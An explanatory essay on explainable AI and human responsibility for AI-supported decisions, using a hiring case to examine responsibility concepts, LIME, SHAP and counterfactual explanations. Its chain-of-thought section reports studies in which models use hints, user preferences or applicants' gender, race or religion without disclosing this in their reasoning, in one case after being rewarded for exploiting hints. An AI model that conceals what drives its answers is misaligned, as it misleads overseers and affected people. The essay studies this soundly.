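# Explainable AI, giving reasons, and human responsibility for AI-supported decisions

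## The problem and the concepts it needs

Research in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many current systems learn from data, and often even their developers can see only the inputs and outputs, without being able to follow the steps between them. XAI researchers build methods that explain a given output, for instance by listing the inputs that influenced it most. Such explanations may help a developer find errors or a company comply with the law. Many advocates of XAI also have a moral purpose. When someone uses an AI system to help make a decision about another person, that person may ask for the reasons and may want somebody to take responsibility for the result. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether explaining the system makes it possible to meet either demand.

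Most of the decisions at issue involve a decision support system, which is software that gives a recommendation or a score to a person who makes the final decision. That person is the decision-maker, and the person she decides about is the affected person. For example, judges in several US states have made parole and sentencing decisions using software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants and found that they matched actual reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), even if that finding is wrong, the investigation showed that the judges did not fully understand how the software arrived at its probabilities, in part because the algorithm was proprietary.

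### A rejected applicant

Philosophers have discussed a simpler case from hiring. Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill a management post. A decision support system ranks the applicants and places April, a well-qualified Black woman, low on the list. Herbert rejects her. April asks why, and who should answer for it. Suppose that the system ranked her low because of her race and sex, and that Herbert did not know this.

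Without the software, the case would be easy to describe. If Herbert had rejected April because she is Black, his prejudice would explain the rejection and he would be to blame for it. But if the system rejects April automatically and nobody at the company opens her file, no person has rejected her. People wrote the program, gathered the data, signed the contract and switched the system on, and any of them could be responsible for her rejection only through something they did earlier.

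If Herbert rejects April on the system's advice, a person has again made the decision and could have done otherwise, which seems like an improvement. But he can honestly tell her only that the system ranked her low and that he followed its advice, not what in her application counted against her. He has also discriminated against her without knowing it, if "discriminated" is the right word.

### Three senses of responsibility

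Calling Herbert responsible for the rejection may mean only that he caused it. A young child can also cause harm, but that doesn't mean the child deserves blame. Moral responsibility requires more than causing something, and philosophers disagree about whether it comes in one form or several.

In 1996 Gary Watson, replying to Susan Wolf, argued that there are two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he held that behaviour is attributable to an agent when it issues from her values and so discloses her "fundamental evaluative orientation". Wolf had thought this a rather superficial kind of assessment. Watson disagreed, but he accepted that holding people responsible involves more than this. We also make demands on one another and treat those who flout them badly, so it matters whether that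 treatment is fair. Watson called this second kind of responsibility accountability. In Levy's formulation, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, people are accountable for an action if it is fair to sanction them for it. For example, if a man's upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult to respect some standard, his violation of it may be fully attributable to him, but it would still be unfair to blame him in full.

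Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability, which concerns the reasons an agent takes to justify what she does. His later book, *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015), ties each sense of responsibility to something different that we care about in other people. Talbert (2016), reviewing the book, lays out the scheme. Attributability concerns the quality of a person's character, and we respond to it with admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of her judgment, and typical responses are approval or disapproval. Accountability concerns her regard for others, and we respond to it with gratitude or anger.

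The following definitions are enough for Herbert's case. An action is attributable to him if it is his own and expresses his values or judgment. He is answerable for it if others can rightly ask him for his reasons. He is morally accountable for it if it is fitting to blame or praise him for it.

A person can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in another. Suppose Herbert, using no software, weighs April's application honestly but gives her lack of experience abroad much more weight than another manager would have. April can ask him why he preferred her rival, and he may come to regret his choice. But he did not slight her, and resentment would be out of place, so he is answerable without being blameworthy. Or suppose a normally conscientious Herbert throws her file away unread one evening on a whim. Shoemaker allows that anger can fit an act like this even though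 it reveals nothing about the agent's character, which makes it a case of moral accountability without attributability. Finally, suppose Herbert cannot see other people's interests as giving him a reason for anything. His contempt for April is attributable to him, and disdain for him is fitting, but on Shoemaker's account he is not answerable for it, since he could not have weighed her interests against his own. Nor does the anger that goes with accountability fit him, because it aims to make its target appreciate what he has done. Talbert doubts this last step. He thinks that some anger at cruelty is fitting whether or not the cruel person is capable of moral conversation, and that such anger is a form of blame.

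Smith (2012) raises a more radical objection in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker that reuses his title. She argues that answerability is "the only kind of moral responsibility there is". On her view, to be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it, and this demand makes sense only for things that reflect one's evaluative judgments. Her main argument against a separate accountability uses one of Shoemaker's examples. George gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, despite her hints, and she is quietly disappointed. Shoemaker considers George only answerable for this, whereas he would be accountable for having affairs. Smith then supposes that Martha one day loses patience and tells George off with evident resentment. Smith argues that he cannot now be responsible in a different sense,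 because he is the same man doing the same thing.

This is a good argument against sorting kinds of responsibility by how the injured party reacts. It is weaker against sorting them by the kind of norm that George broke, and Shoemaker, as Smith points out, uses both criteria. Both accept that asking Herbert for his reasons differs from settling how severely to treat him, and it is useful to have separate words for these. Smith's condition also raises a difficulty, whoever is right. If Herbert follows the ranking, his decision certainly reflects a judgment about the software, but it is much less clear that it reflects any judgment about April.

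"Accountability" has another sense, which has little to do with Watson's. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, contrasts a noisy neighbour with an employee. The neighbour violates general standards of decency and law, and others may blame him. The employee owes her employer an account of her work under her contract, and she may owe it even if she has wronged nobody. People who do not say which sense they mean misunderstand each other. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which political scientists have found to be remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Herbert could be in a similar position if his employer is satisfied but the applicant has heard nothing. The word therefore needs a qualifier. Moral accountability, as above, is being a fitting target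 of blame or praise. Institutional accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people praise and blame voluntary acts, and pardon, and sometimes pity, involuntary ones. He held that an act is involuntary if it happens under compulsion or through ignorance, and voluntary if its "moving principle" lies in the agent and the agent is aware of the particular circumstances. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) takes from this the two conditions that most modern discussions use. According to the control condition, an agent is responsible for an action only if she had sufficient control over it. According to the epistemic condition,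 she must also have known, or been able to know, what she was doing.

The epistemic condition is harder to state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems that he is not to blame. Philosophers have proposed four things he might have to be aware of to be blameworthy: what he is doing under the relevant description (starting a treadmill), what makes it wrong, what its consequences may be, and that he could do something else. Philosophers dispute each of these. Some also hold that he must have these things consciously in mind, while others reply that people could then escape blame just by not thinking about what they do. Most agree, though, that ignorance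 is no excuse if it is the agent's own fault, for example if John had thrown away the instruction booklet unread.

Suppose the company lets Herbert overrule the ranking whenever he likes. He then has control, at least on paper, and he knows that he is rejecting April. But he does not know that he is rejecting her because of her race and sex, and in this he resembles John with his supposed light switch. If the vendor had warned him that the system treats applicants like April badly, and he had put the warning in a drawer, he would be closer to the John who threw away the booklet. One of the main arguments for explainable AI starts here, because an explanation of the ranking might have given Herbert the knowledge he lacked.

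Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from control instead. He argues that with an ordinary machine it is fairly clear who is responsible: the operator answers for whatever the machine does within its specification, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from it. For example, the user is responsible if a candle in proper use burns the house down, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. This division fails for machines that learn while in operation. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and could not have ruled it out either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Nobody had enough control over the outcome to be responsible for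 it. A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm and there is no human whom others can fittingly hold responsible.

Matthias claims only that no one is responsible for this particular failure. He grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without advertising the dangers. A hiring system that stopped learning before the company bought it would be easier to test than his elevator, although he thinks the only way to find out what a neural network has learned is to give it inputs and observe the outputs.

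An obvious remedy is to put a person at the end of the process. Matthias considers this in a footnote, for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, and dismisses it because the system is meant for places where no expert is available. That objection does not apply to Herbert, who is available and competent. But Matthias says elsewhere that supervision is impossible where the machine has an informational advantage over the operator. A ranking based on patterns Herbert has never seen could well give the machine that advantage. If so, he could refuse the advice but would have no way to judge it.

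The problem of many hands is distinct from Matthias's gap, though the two often occur together. It arises when several people contribute to a harm and it is hard to determine who is responsible for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients within two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three of them. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports all played a part, and the two researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame a single person. Many people may be at fault in such a case, unlike in Matthias's gap, where everyone may have acted properly.

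Coeckelbergh adds that AI also involves "many things", such as sensors, programs and datasets, each with its own history. Some of the people involved will have an interest in playing down their part. A common reply is that responsibility is distributed among all of them, but he notes that this leaves open how to distribute it. Records that show which people and systems contributed what, known as traceability, help with that. With Herbert in place, April at least knows whom to ask first, although that does not mean he is at fault.

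### Reasons, and the claim to be tested

April also asked why. A motivating reason is a consideration on which someone acts, and it can be false. Suppose a man takes an umbrella to work because he has read that it will rain, but he was looking at yesterday's forecast and the day stays dry. His motivating reason was that it would rain. This was not a normative reason, which is a fact that counts for or against an action. Ice on the pavement outside his door is a normative reason for him to wear boots, whether or not he has noticed it. A reason explanation explains an action by the agent's motivating reasons. It lets others see what the agent thought counted in favour of the action, though they may still conclude that he was mistaken.

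Some answers to a why-question give neither sort of reason. Smith's example is "Why are you so short?", which can at most be a request for an explanation, because it would make no sense to demand that a person justify her height. An account of how a model came to give April a low score might also give neither sort. It could correctly identify what lowered the score without showing whether any of that counted against hiring her, or whether Herbert thought it did.

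The hope that connects XAI with responsibility is that explaining the model will restore both reasons for April and somebody who is responsible for her rejection. The reasoning behind this hope has five steps.

1. Explanation: some method produces an account of the ranking that matches what actually produced it.
2. Reason: what the account contains is a reason for or against rejecting April, or at least lets someone find one.
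3. Decision-maker: Herbert understands the account and can use it to tell good advice from bad.
4. Attribution: the decision he then takes is his own, so that he is answerable for it and, if it is wrong, open to blame.
5. Answer: April receives reasons that she can understand and dispute.

Much of the literature concentrates on what the decision-maker needs to know. Coeckelbergh argues that this is one-sided, because responsibility is a relation between decision-makers and the people they decide about. On his view, decision-makers owe those people reasons, and this may be the primary justification for demanding explainable systems.

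## What explanation methods produce

An account of the ranking must match what actually produced the ranking before anyone can ask whether the account gives April a reason. Researchers call this match faithfulness. A company can pursue it by using an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow from inputs to output, or by using a complicated model and adding a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterward. Language models do not fit this division neatly, because they can write out reasoning of their own.

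With a complicated model it is hard to check an explanation, because nobody knows what the right one would be. A toy model makes this easier. Suppose Herbert's system looks at only two facts about an applicant. Let Y = 1 if she attended Yale and B = 1 if a bribe secured her place there, and otherwise let each be 0. The score is

4Y(1 − B) − 2B

and the pass mark is 3. In this version of the story April went to Yale thanks to a bribe, so Y = B = 1 and she scores −2.

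### Scores that people can read

A points-based score adds or subtracts points for a short list of facts and compares the total with a threshold. In the toy model the points for Yale also depend on the bribe, but anyone can still work through the formula by hand. An honest Yale graduate gets 4 points and passes, and an applicant with neither Yale nor a bribe gets 0. The bribe takes 2 points off April's score and also cancels the 4 points she would have earned for Yale. The formula is enough to show this, without a further explanation method. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that a simple model is its own best explanation.

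But the formula does not show why Yale should be worth 4 points. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) makes this point about early rule-based systems such as MYCIN, which identified bacteria. One MYCIN rule took a bacterium's stain and shape as strong evidence that it was Neisseria. The people who wrote the rule had already decided why those features mattered, but the explanation left out their reasons.

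A model can also be simple in form and still unreadable. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a linear score, no user can understand why the score came out as it did (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). A simple model that performs as well as a complicated one may be hard to find or may not exist, which is a particular problem with text and images, according to *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026). April's CV and cover letter are text, so a company that wants software to assess them will probably use a model that nobody can read and look for an explanation afterwards.

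### Fitting a line near one case

One option is to imitate the complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME needs only the ability to run the model. It makes many altered copies of April's file by deleting parts at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with a handful of features. In symbols, for a model f and a file x, the explanation is

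$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here G is the set of simple models to choose from, π_x gives the weight of each copy, L measures how badly g imitates f on the weighted copies, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The result is a short list of features, each with a positive or negative weight.

An explanation can expose a bad model that seems trustworthy from its accuracy alone. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right 94% of the time on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

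April's case allows only four possible files, so one can fit the line to all of them. Their scores are 4 for Yale without a bribe, 0 for neither, and −2 for a bribe with or without Yale. If all four files count equally, the best fit gives Yale +2 and the bribe −4. If each change to April's file cuts a file's weight to a third, the best fit gives +1 and −5. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the best fit approaches 0 and −6. Yale is worth 4 points without the bribe and nothing with it, but a linear explanation has to give it a single number. That number depends on how the user weights the files, which the scoring model does not determine.

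Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggest estimating how well the linear explanation fits and telling the user. They also note that some types of explanation cannot express certain behaviour. For example, a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro is responding to the colour of the whole picture, which a list of the patches that mattered cannot show.

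### Sharing out the score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a calculation from cooperative game theory. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs 10 dollars, and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob, who has a worse rating, books first, the ride costs 15 dollars, and adding Alice costs another 5. Each person pays the average of what they add to the fare in the two cases, so Alice pays 7.50 dollars and Bob pays 12.50.

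In SHAP, features take the place of passengers and the model's output takes the place of the fare. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the output one would expect from knowing only the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the sum is the average change in the output when i is added, over all orderings. The values add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline, which is the output expected when nothing is known about the case. Lundberg and Lee show that these are the only additive attributions that add up in this way, give absent features zero, and never lower a feature's value when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

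SHAP normally computes its baseline from many people's data, but for April a single comparison applicant with Y = B = 0 is enough. Adding Yale first raises the score from 0 to 4, and adding the bribe then lowers it to −2, a change of −6. If the bribe is added first, the score falls to −2 and adding Yale changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, Yale contributes +2 and the bribe −4, which add up to April's score of −2.

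Yale did not help April. She would still score −2 without it, because the bribe cancels all its value. The arithmetic behind "+2 for Yale" is right, but someone who sees that figure will conclude that Yale helped her. The +2 comes entirely from the order in which Yale is added before the bribe. It also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an honest Yale graduate, April's values are 0 for Yale and −6 for the bribe.

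A different scoring rule, 2Y − 4B, would give the same values against the original baseline. That rule subtracts 4 points for the bribe and cancels nothing. April cannot tell from the output which of the two rules the company used.

In larger models, it is also hard to estimate v(S) properly, because that requires knowing how the features occur together in real people. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer a shortcut that treats the features as independent, but the calculation can then rely on very unlikely cases. Even April's values depend partly on the score of an applicant who bribed her way into Yale and never attended it.

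### The smallest change that passes

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to be different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* turns this into a search for the closest altered file x′ whose output reaches a target y′:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second is the distance from the original file. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The paper suggests measuring distance by adding up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. This tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result is short enough to tell someone.

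For April, the search finds only one answer. Without the bribe she would score 4 and pass, whereas removing Yale leaves her at −2 and removing both leaves her at 0. Anyone who can run the model can check this. But she would also score 4 without the bribe if the rule were 4Y − 6B, under which the bribe only subtracts 6 points and Yale keeps its value. The counterfactual therefore doesn't separate the bribe's two roles, and neither do the Shapley values. A patient reader could reconstruct the whole formula from both outputs and the baseline score, but only because there are four possible files, whereas thirty yes-or-no features would allow over a billion.

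The counterfactual also keeps Yale in April's file. If the bribe got her into Yale, she might not have gone there without it, in which case she would have scored 0. The explanation correctly describes how the model scores an altered file, but not what would have happened to April.

Sometimes the altered file describes a person who could not exist. The paper tests its method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search, using a simple measure of distance, returned values of 0.3 and −0.4. A version that allowed only 0 or 1 for race gave one student a grade-point average of −1.6 and another 8.4. The same kind of search, applied to images, finds changes that flip the classification but are too small for people to notice.

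Counterfactual explanations can also fail to reveal discrimination, which matters more for the April whom the system ranked low because of her race and sex. A counterfactual that changes her race is evidence that race affected her score, but one that leaves her race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because a smaller change to something else may have been enough for her to pass. She could therefore receive a true explanation about her years of experience and learn nothing about the discrimination. The paper concludes that large-scale statistical analysis is generally better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering systematic bias.

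### Disagreement between methods

Researchers noticed early on that explanation methods can give conflicting results. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings, which its inventors chose by rule of thumb, do not yield Shapley values. In the same year, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* reported that local approximations can give widely varying estimates of importance even for a model with a single input variable. Ribeiro and colleagues had called LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in its explanations, including the random sampling.

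More sampling would reduce the noise but not remove every disagreement. The calculations above gave Yale +2, +1 or 0 without any randomness, because they measured slightly different things. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that explanations of a decision are almost never unique. They add that a complete account of a model would be incomprehensible to people, and that any account people can understand will be only approximately correct.

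In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further. They argue that post hoc methods explain one model with a second, simpler one. If the second were completely faithful to the first, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining, so the second must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This seems right about a simple model that stands in for the whole of a complicated one. The argument is weaker for a single counterfactual, which can be exactly true while covering very little. April's problem is that she cannot tell from her counterfactual what it leaves out.

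### What language models write about their answers

A language model can give Herbert a recommendation and several paragraphs supporting it. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such text is not an explanation, although it looks much more like one than a list of weights does. When someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and produces more text by the same process, without access to a record of how it produced the earlier text. Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief with invented cases. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was.

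The argument works best for explanations that someone requests after the answer. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this text becomes part of the input for what follows, so it can at least influence the answer. Experiments have to test whether it also reports the other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to correctly describe, at some level of abstraction, the causes at work in the model's computation. Most experiments test only whether the text mentions one factor that the experimenters know affected the answer.

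In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A or a line of fake metadata containing the answer. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude on harder problems raised the figure at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases and, in most of the test settings, mentioned the hint less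 than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the main test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Across 498 questions and six kinds of hint, there were 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, and averaged 69.7%. Acknowledgement was most common for hints that involved breaking rules (79.4% for a stolen answer key) and least common for a claim that the model had given the same answer before (35.5%).

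These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but the two studies are hard to compare. R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young thinks part of the difference comes from his more explicit hints and looser standard for acknowledgement. His own average rises to 82.6% when a different automatic judge scores the same transcripts. A percentage for "faithfulness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and which judge scored the transcripts.

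Herbert may see only the final answer, and Young also found that answers mention the hint much less often than the reasoning does. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may leave it out because answers are usually short and omit a great deal. In either case, Herbert cannot tell from such an answer that the reasoning mentioned the hint.

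Critics of these experiments reply that an omission does not make the rest of the text false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a text may also mention a hint that played no part in the reasoning. The tests may also make models look less faithful than they usually are. Anthropic concedes that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. Both replies are fair, but they don't help April much. An account of her rejection that is accurate but leaves out the part her race played omits what she most needs to know. And a model can probably sort job applications without much written reasoning.

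Newer experiments use more realistic influences than exam hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leaning. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as an email lookup, and either as a plain summary or as raw emails or notes. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to state in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer if the information had come through a tool, and even less likely if it had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A hiring assistant with access to Herbert's inbox could therefore pick up his preferences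 and follow them without mentioning this in its reasoning.

In the experiment closest to April's case, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) had seven models decide on job interviews, loans and university admissions. For each task, a language model looked at 30 of the applications and proposed features that might affect the decisions. It then wrote two versions of each application that differed, as far as possible, in only one feature. The researchers counted a feature as an unstated bias if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the models' reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

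In hiring, five of the seven models showed gender effects that their reasoning did not mention, and five showed unmentioned effects of race or ethnicity. Most were shifts of 3 to 5 percentage points. In lending, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one such pair, with identical finances, the reasoning presented the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who saw only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision.

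All the gender effects favoured women and all the racial and ethnic effects favoured minorities, so the study doesn't support the assumption that such a model would mark April down for being a Black woman. It does support the worry that if a model did so, its stated reasoning would not reveal it. This evidence calls for caution because about a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and some rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended feature. The method also misses any bias that nobody thought to propose. But when the researchers planted secret biases in a model, the method caught 85% of them.

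Some methods examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its written explanations. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) compute how strongly each neuron supports a given proposition, and report that intervening on neurons changes the output as expected. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. The researchers also gave an AI agent three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or features, and asked it to predict the effect of such edits. The agent did no better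 with any of the tools than by reading the transcript alone. Training models to predict how edits would change their own answers improved their predictions, including in settings unlike the training data, which suggests that the failures Sarkar described are partly a matter of training.

Herbert's employer could not easily look up how its own system performs. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some but measure different things, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety reports. The employer could run its own version of Arcuschin and colleagues' test by changing only the name on April's application and scoring it again. One pair would prove little, because an effect of 3 to 5 points becomes visible only over hundreds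 or thousands of applications.

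## Whether a model's explanation is a reason

Tests and explanation methods can at best show April what produced her ranking. Suppose one of them did this perfectly, and she learned that her lack of experience abroad had lowered her score by several points. Philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation can state reasons or only causes. Her lack of experience sounds like a reason for rejecting her, but it may be only a cause of the model's output. A manager's low blood sugar, for example, may help explain why he rejected someone, but nobody would call it his reason. Some philosophers think that April should be asking for something else.

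### Reasons without awareness

The philosophers who devised the case of Herbert and April think that software can have reasons. They mean motivating reasons, because a system, like a person, may rely on something false or irrelevant. The usual philosophical definition also requires that such a reason count, in the agent's eyes, in favour of what she does. They propose a functional account, on which "in the agent's eyes" does not imply awareness.

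1. A piece of information is a motivating reason if it plays the right role in producing what an agent or system does, whether or not anyone is aware of it.
2. In some decision support systems, information about applicants plays this role in producing the recommendations.
3. So these systems have motivating reasons, and one can explain a recommendation by stating them.

The argument requires an account of "the right role", though it does not require that the system deliberates. Merely causing the output can't be enough, since a failing memory chip might lower April's score without being the system's reason for anything. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them. A system that works well does not give good recommendations by luck. Across many different cases, its output changes with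 the facts that really favour one applicant over another, so it is natural to describe the system as responding to those facts.

This excludes the memory chip but seems to include the thermostat, which reliably turns on the heating because the room is cold. A defender can say that thermostats have reasons in a very thin sense, or can require more than reliability and explain what else is needed. The premise also gives April the least support when she most needs it, which is when a system marks her down for her race. Such a system may work well for most applicants, but in her case it is not responding to any fact that counts against hiring her. The functional account still classifies her race as the system's motivating reason, and a bad one.

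On this account, a reason explanation must list the information that counted for and against the recommendation, with the weight of each item. It must also identify modifiers, which are facts that change how other facts count, such as disablers and attenuators. A disabler stops a fact from being a reason when it otherwise would be, and an attenuator makes a reason weaker. In the toy model, Yale is a reason for hiring April with a weight of 4, while the bribe both disables that reason and counts against her with a weight of 2. Neither the Shapley values nor the counterfactual separated the bribe's two roles.

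Herbert might need to know the bribe's two effects separately. Suppose he is unscrupulous and thinks a family able to buy a place at Yale would bring the company useful connections. He agrees with the system that the bribe cancels the value of the degree, but he counts it in April's favour, while the system counts it against her. If he learns only that she would have passed without the bribe, he can't tell how far he and the system agree.

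A reason explanation may leave things out. People usually mention one or two considerations when they explain their own actions, and a system's explanation can be equally selective, as long as everything it mentions actually contributed to the output. Defenders of the account admit that this condition is hard to meet. A neural network may have learned its task without anything that resembles a decision process. Any such process may be spread over so many artificial neurons that nobody can find it, or be too complicated for people to understand. The defenders suggest building a simpler system that works with identifiable reasons and gives nearly the same recommendations as the original for similar applicants, much as LIME fits a line near one case. They add that explanations of human action also simplify what happens in the brain.

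A stand-in can agree with the original system about every applicant in the neighbourhood and still rely on different factors. If nearly all the Black applicants come from a few postcodes, a system that uses race and one that uses postcodes may produce almost the same rankings. A reason explanation built from the second would then give April the wrong reason for a decision made by the first.

### The objection from concerns and beliefs

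Better methods might remove that difficulty. Graff (2025) raises another in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, which would remain even if a method correctly reported every influence on the output. The argument has five steps.

1. A reason explanation explains a decision by the decision-maker's motivating reasons.
2. There are two main families of views about how it does this. On causal or dispositional views, it refers to states of the decision-maker that bring the decision about. On interpretative views, it shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective.
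3. On the first kind of view, those states must ground a normative attitude, such as taking something to count in favour of the decision. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could do that.
4. On the second kind, whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker took something to matter, and answer them accurately. The decision-maker must also have beliefs and concerns that people can recognise. Black-box models and the methods that explain them do not meet these conditions.
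5. So on neither view does XAI provide reason explanations. Causal explanation describes its output better.

The fourth step is easiest to see in a conversation. Herbert tells April that he preferred someone with experience abroad, and she asks why that matters. He says that the job includes running an office in Singapore. She asks whether a new manager could learn this on the job, and he says that the last two who tried it resigned. With each answer April learns more about what he cares about and what he believes, and she can dispute either. If she had only a list of feature weights, she would find no answer to her first question there. An engineer could tell her how the model came to give experience abroad that weight, but this would not explain why it matters for the job.

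Someone who accepts the functional account will reject the third step. On that account, playing the right role is all there is to treating something as a reason, so there is no further attitude for the model's states to ground. Graff's objection requires such an attitude. More facts about neural networks are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because the two sides also disagree about what a motivating reason is in people.

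Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* offers a way to resist the fourth step. It relies on Daniel Dennett's theory of intentional systems, as Michels (2024) explains in *Zerilli*, a teaching summary of the paper. Dennett held that one may treat a thing as having beliefs and desires, and as acting rationally on them, if this is a good way to predict what it will do. Chess players do this when they expect a program to protect its queen. On this theory, a model has whatever beliefs and concerns make the best sense of its behaviour.

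This reply can sacrifice accuracy, which Graff requires of answers. Zerilli accepts that XAI has put ease of understanding ahead of completeness, and even of realism, and he considers this broadly the right approach. But an interpretation of the hiring system as looking for experienced managers might predict nearly all its rankings and still be wrong about April. Schmidt has since made a stronger claim on behalf of the defenders, in a talk at Utrecht University's workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026). She and her co-authors argue that explanations that cite a system's practical reasons can faithfully describe what drives its outputs. If they are right, such explanations can meet the demand for accuracy at least sometimes, but the defenders would still have to show that the system has concerns.

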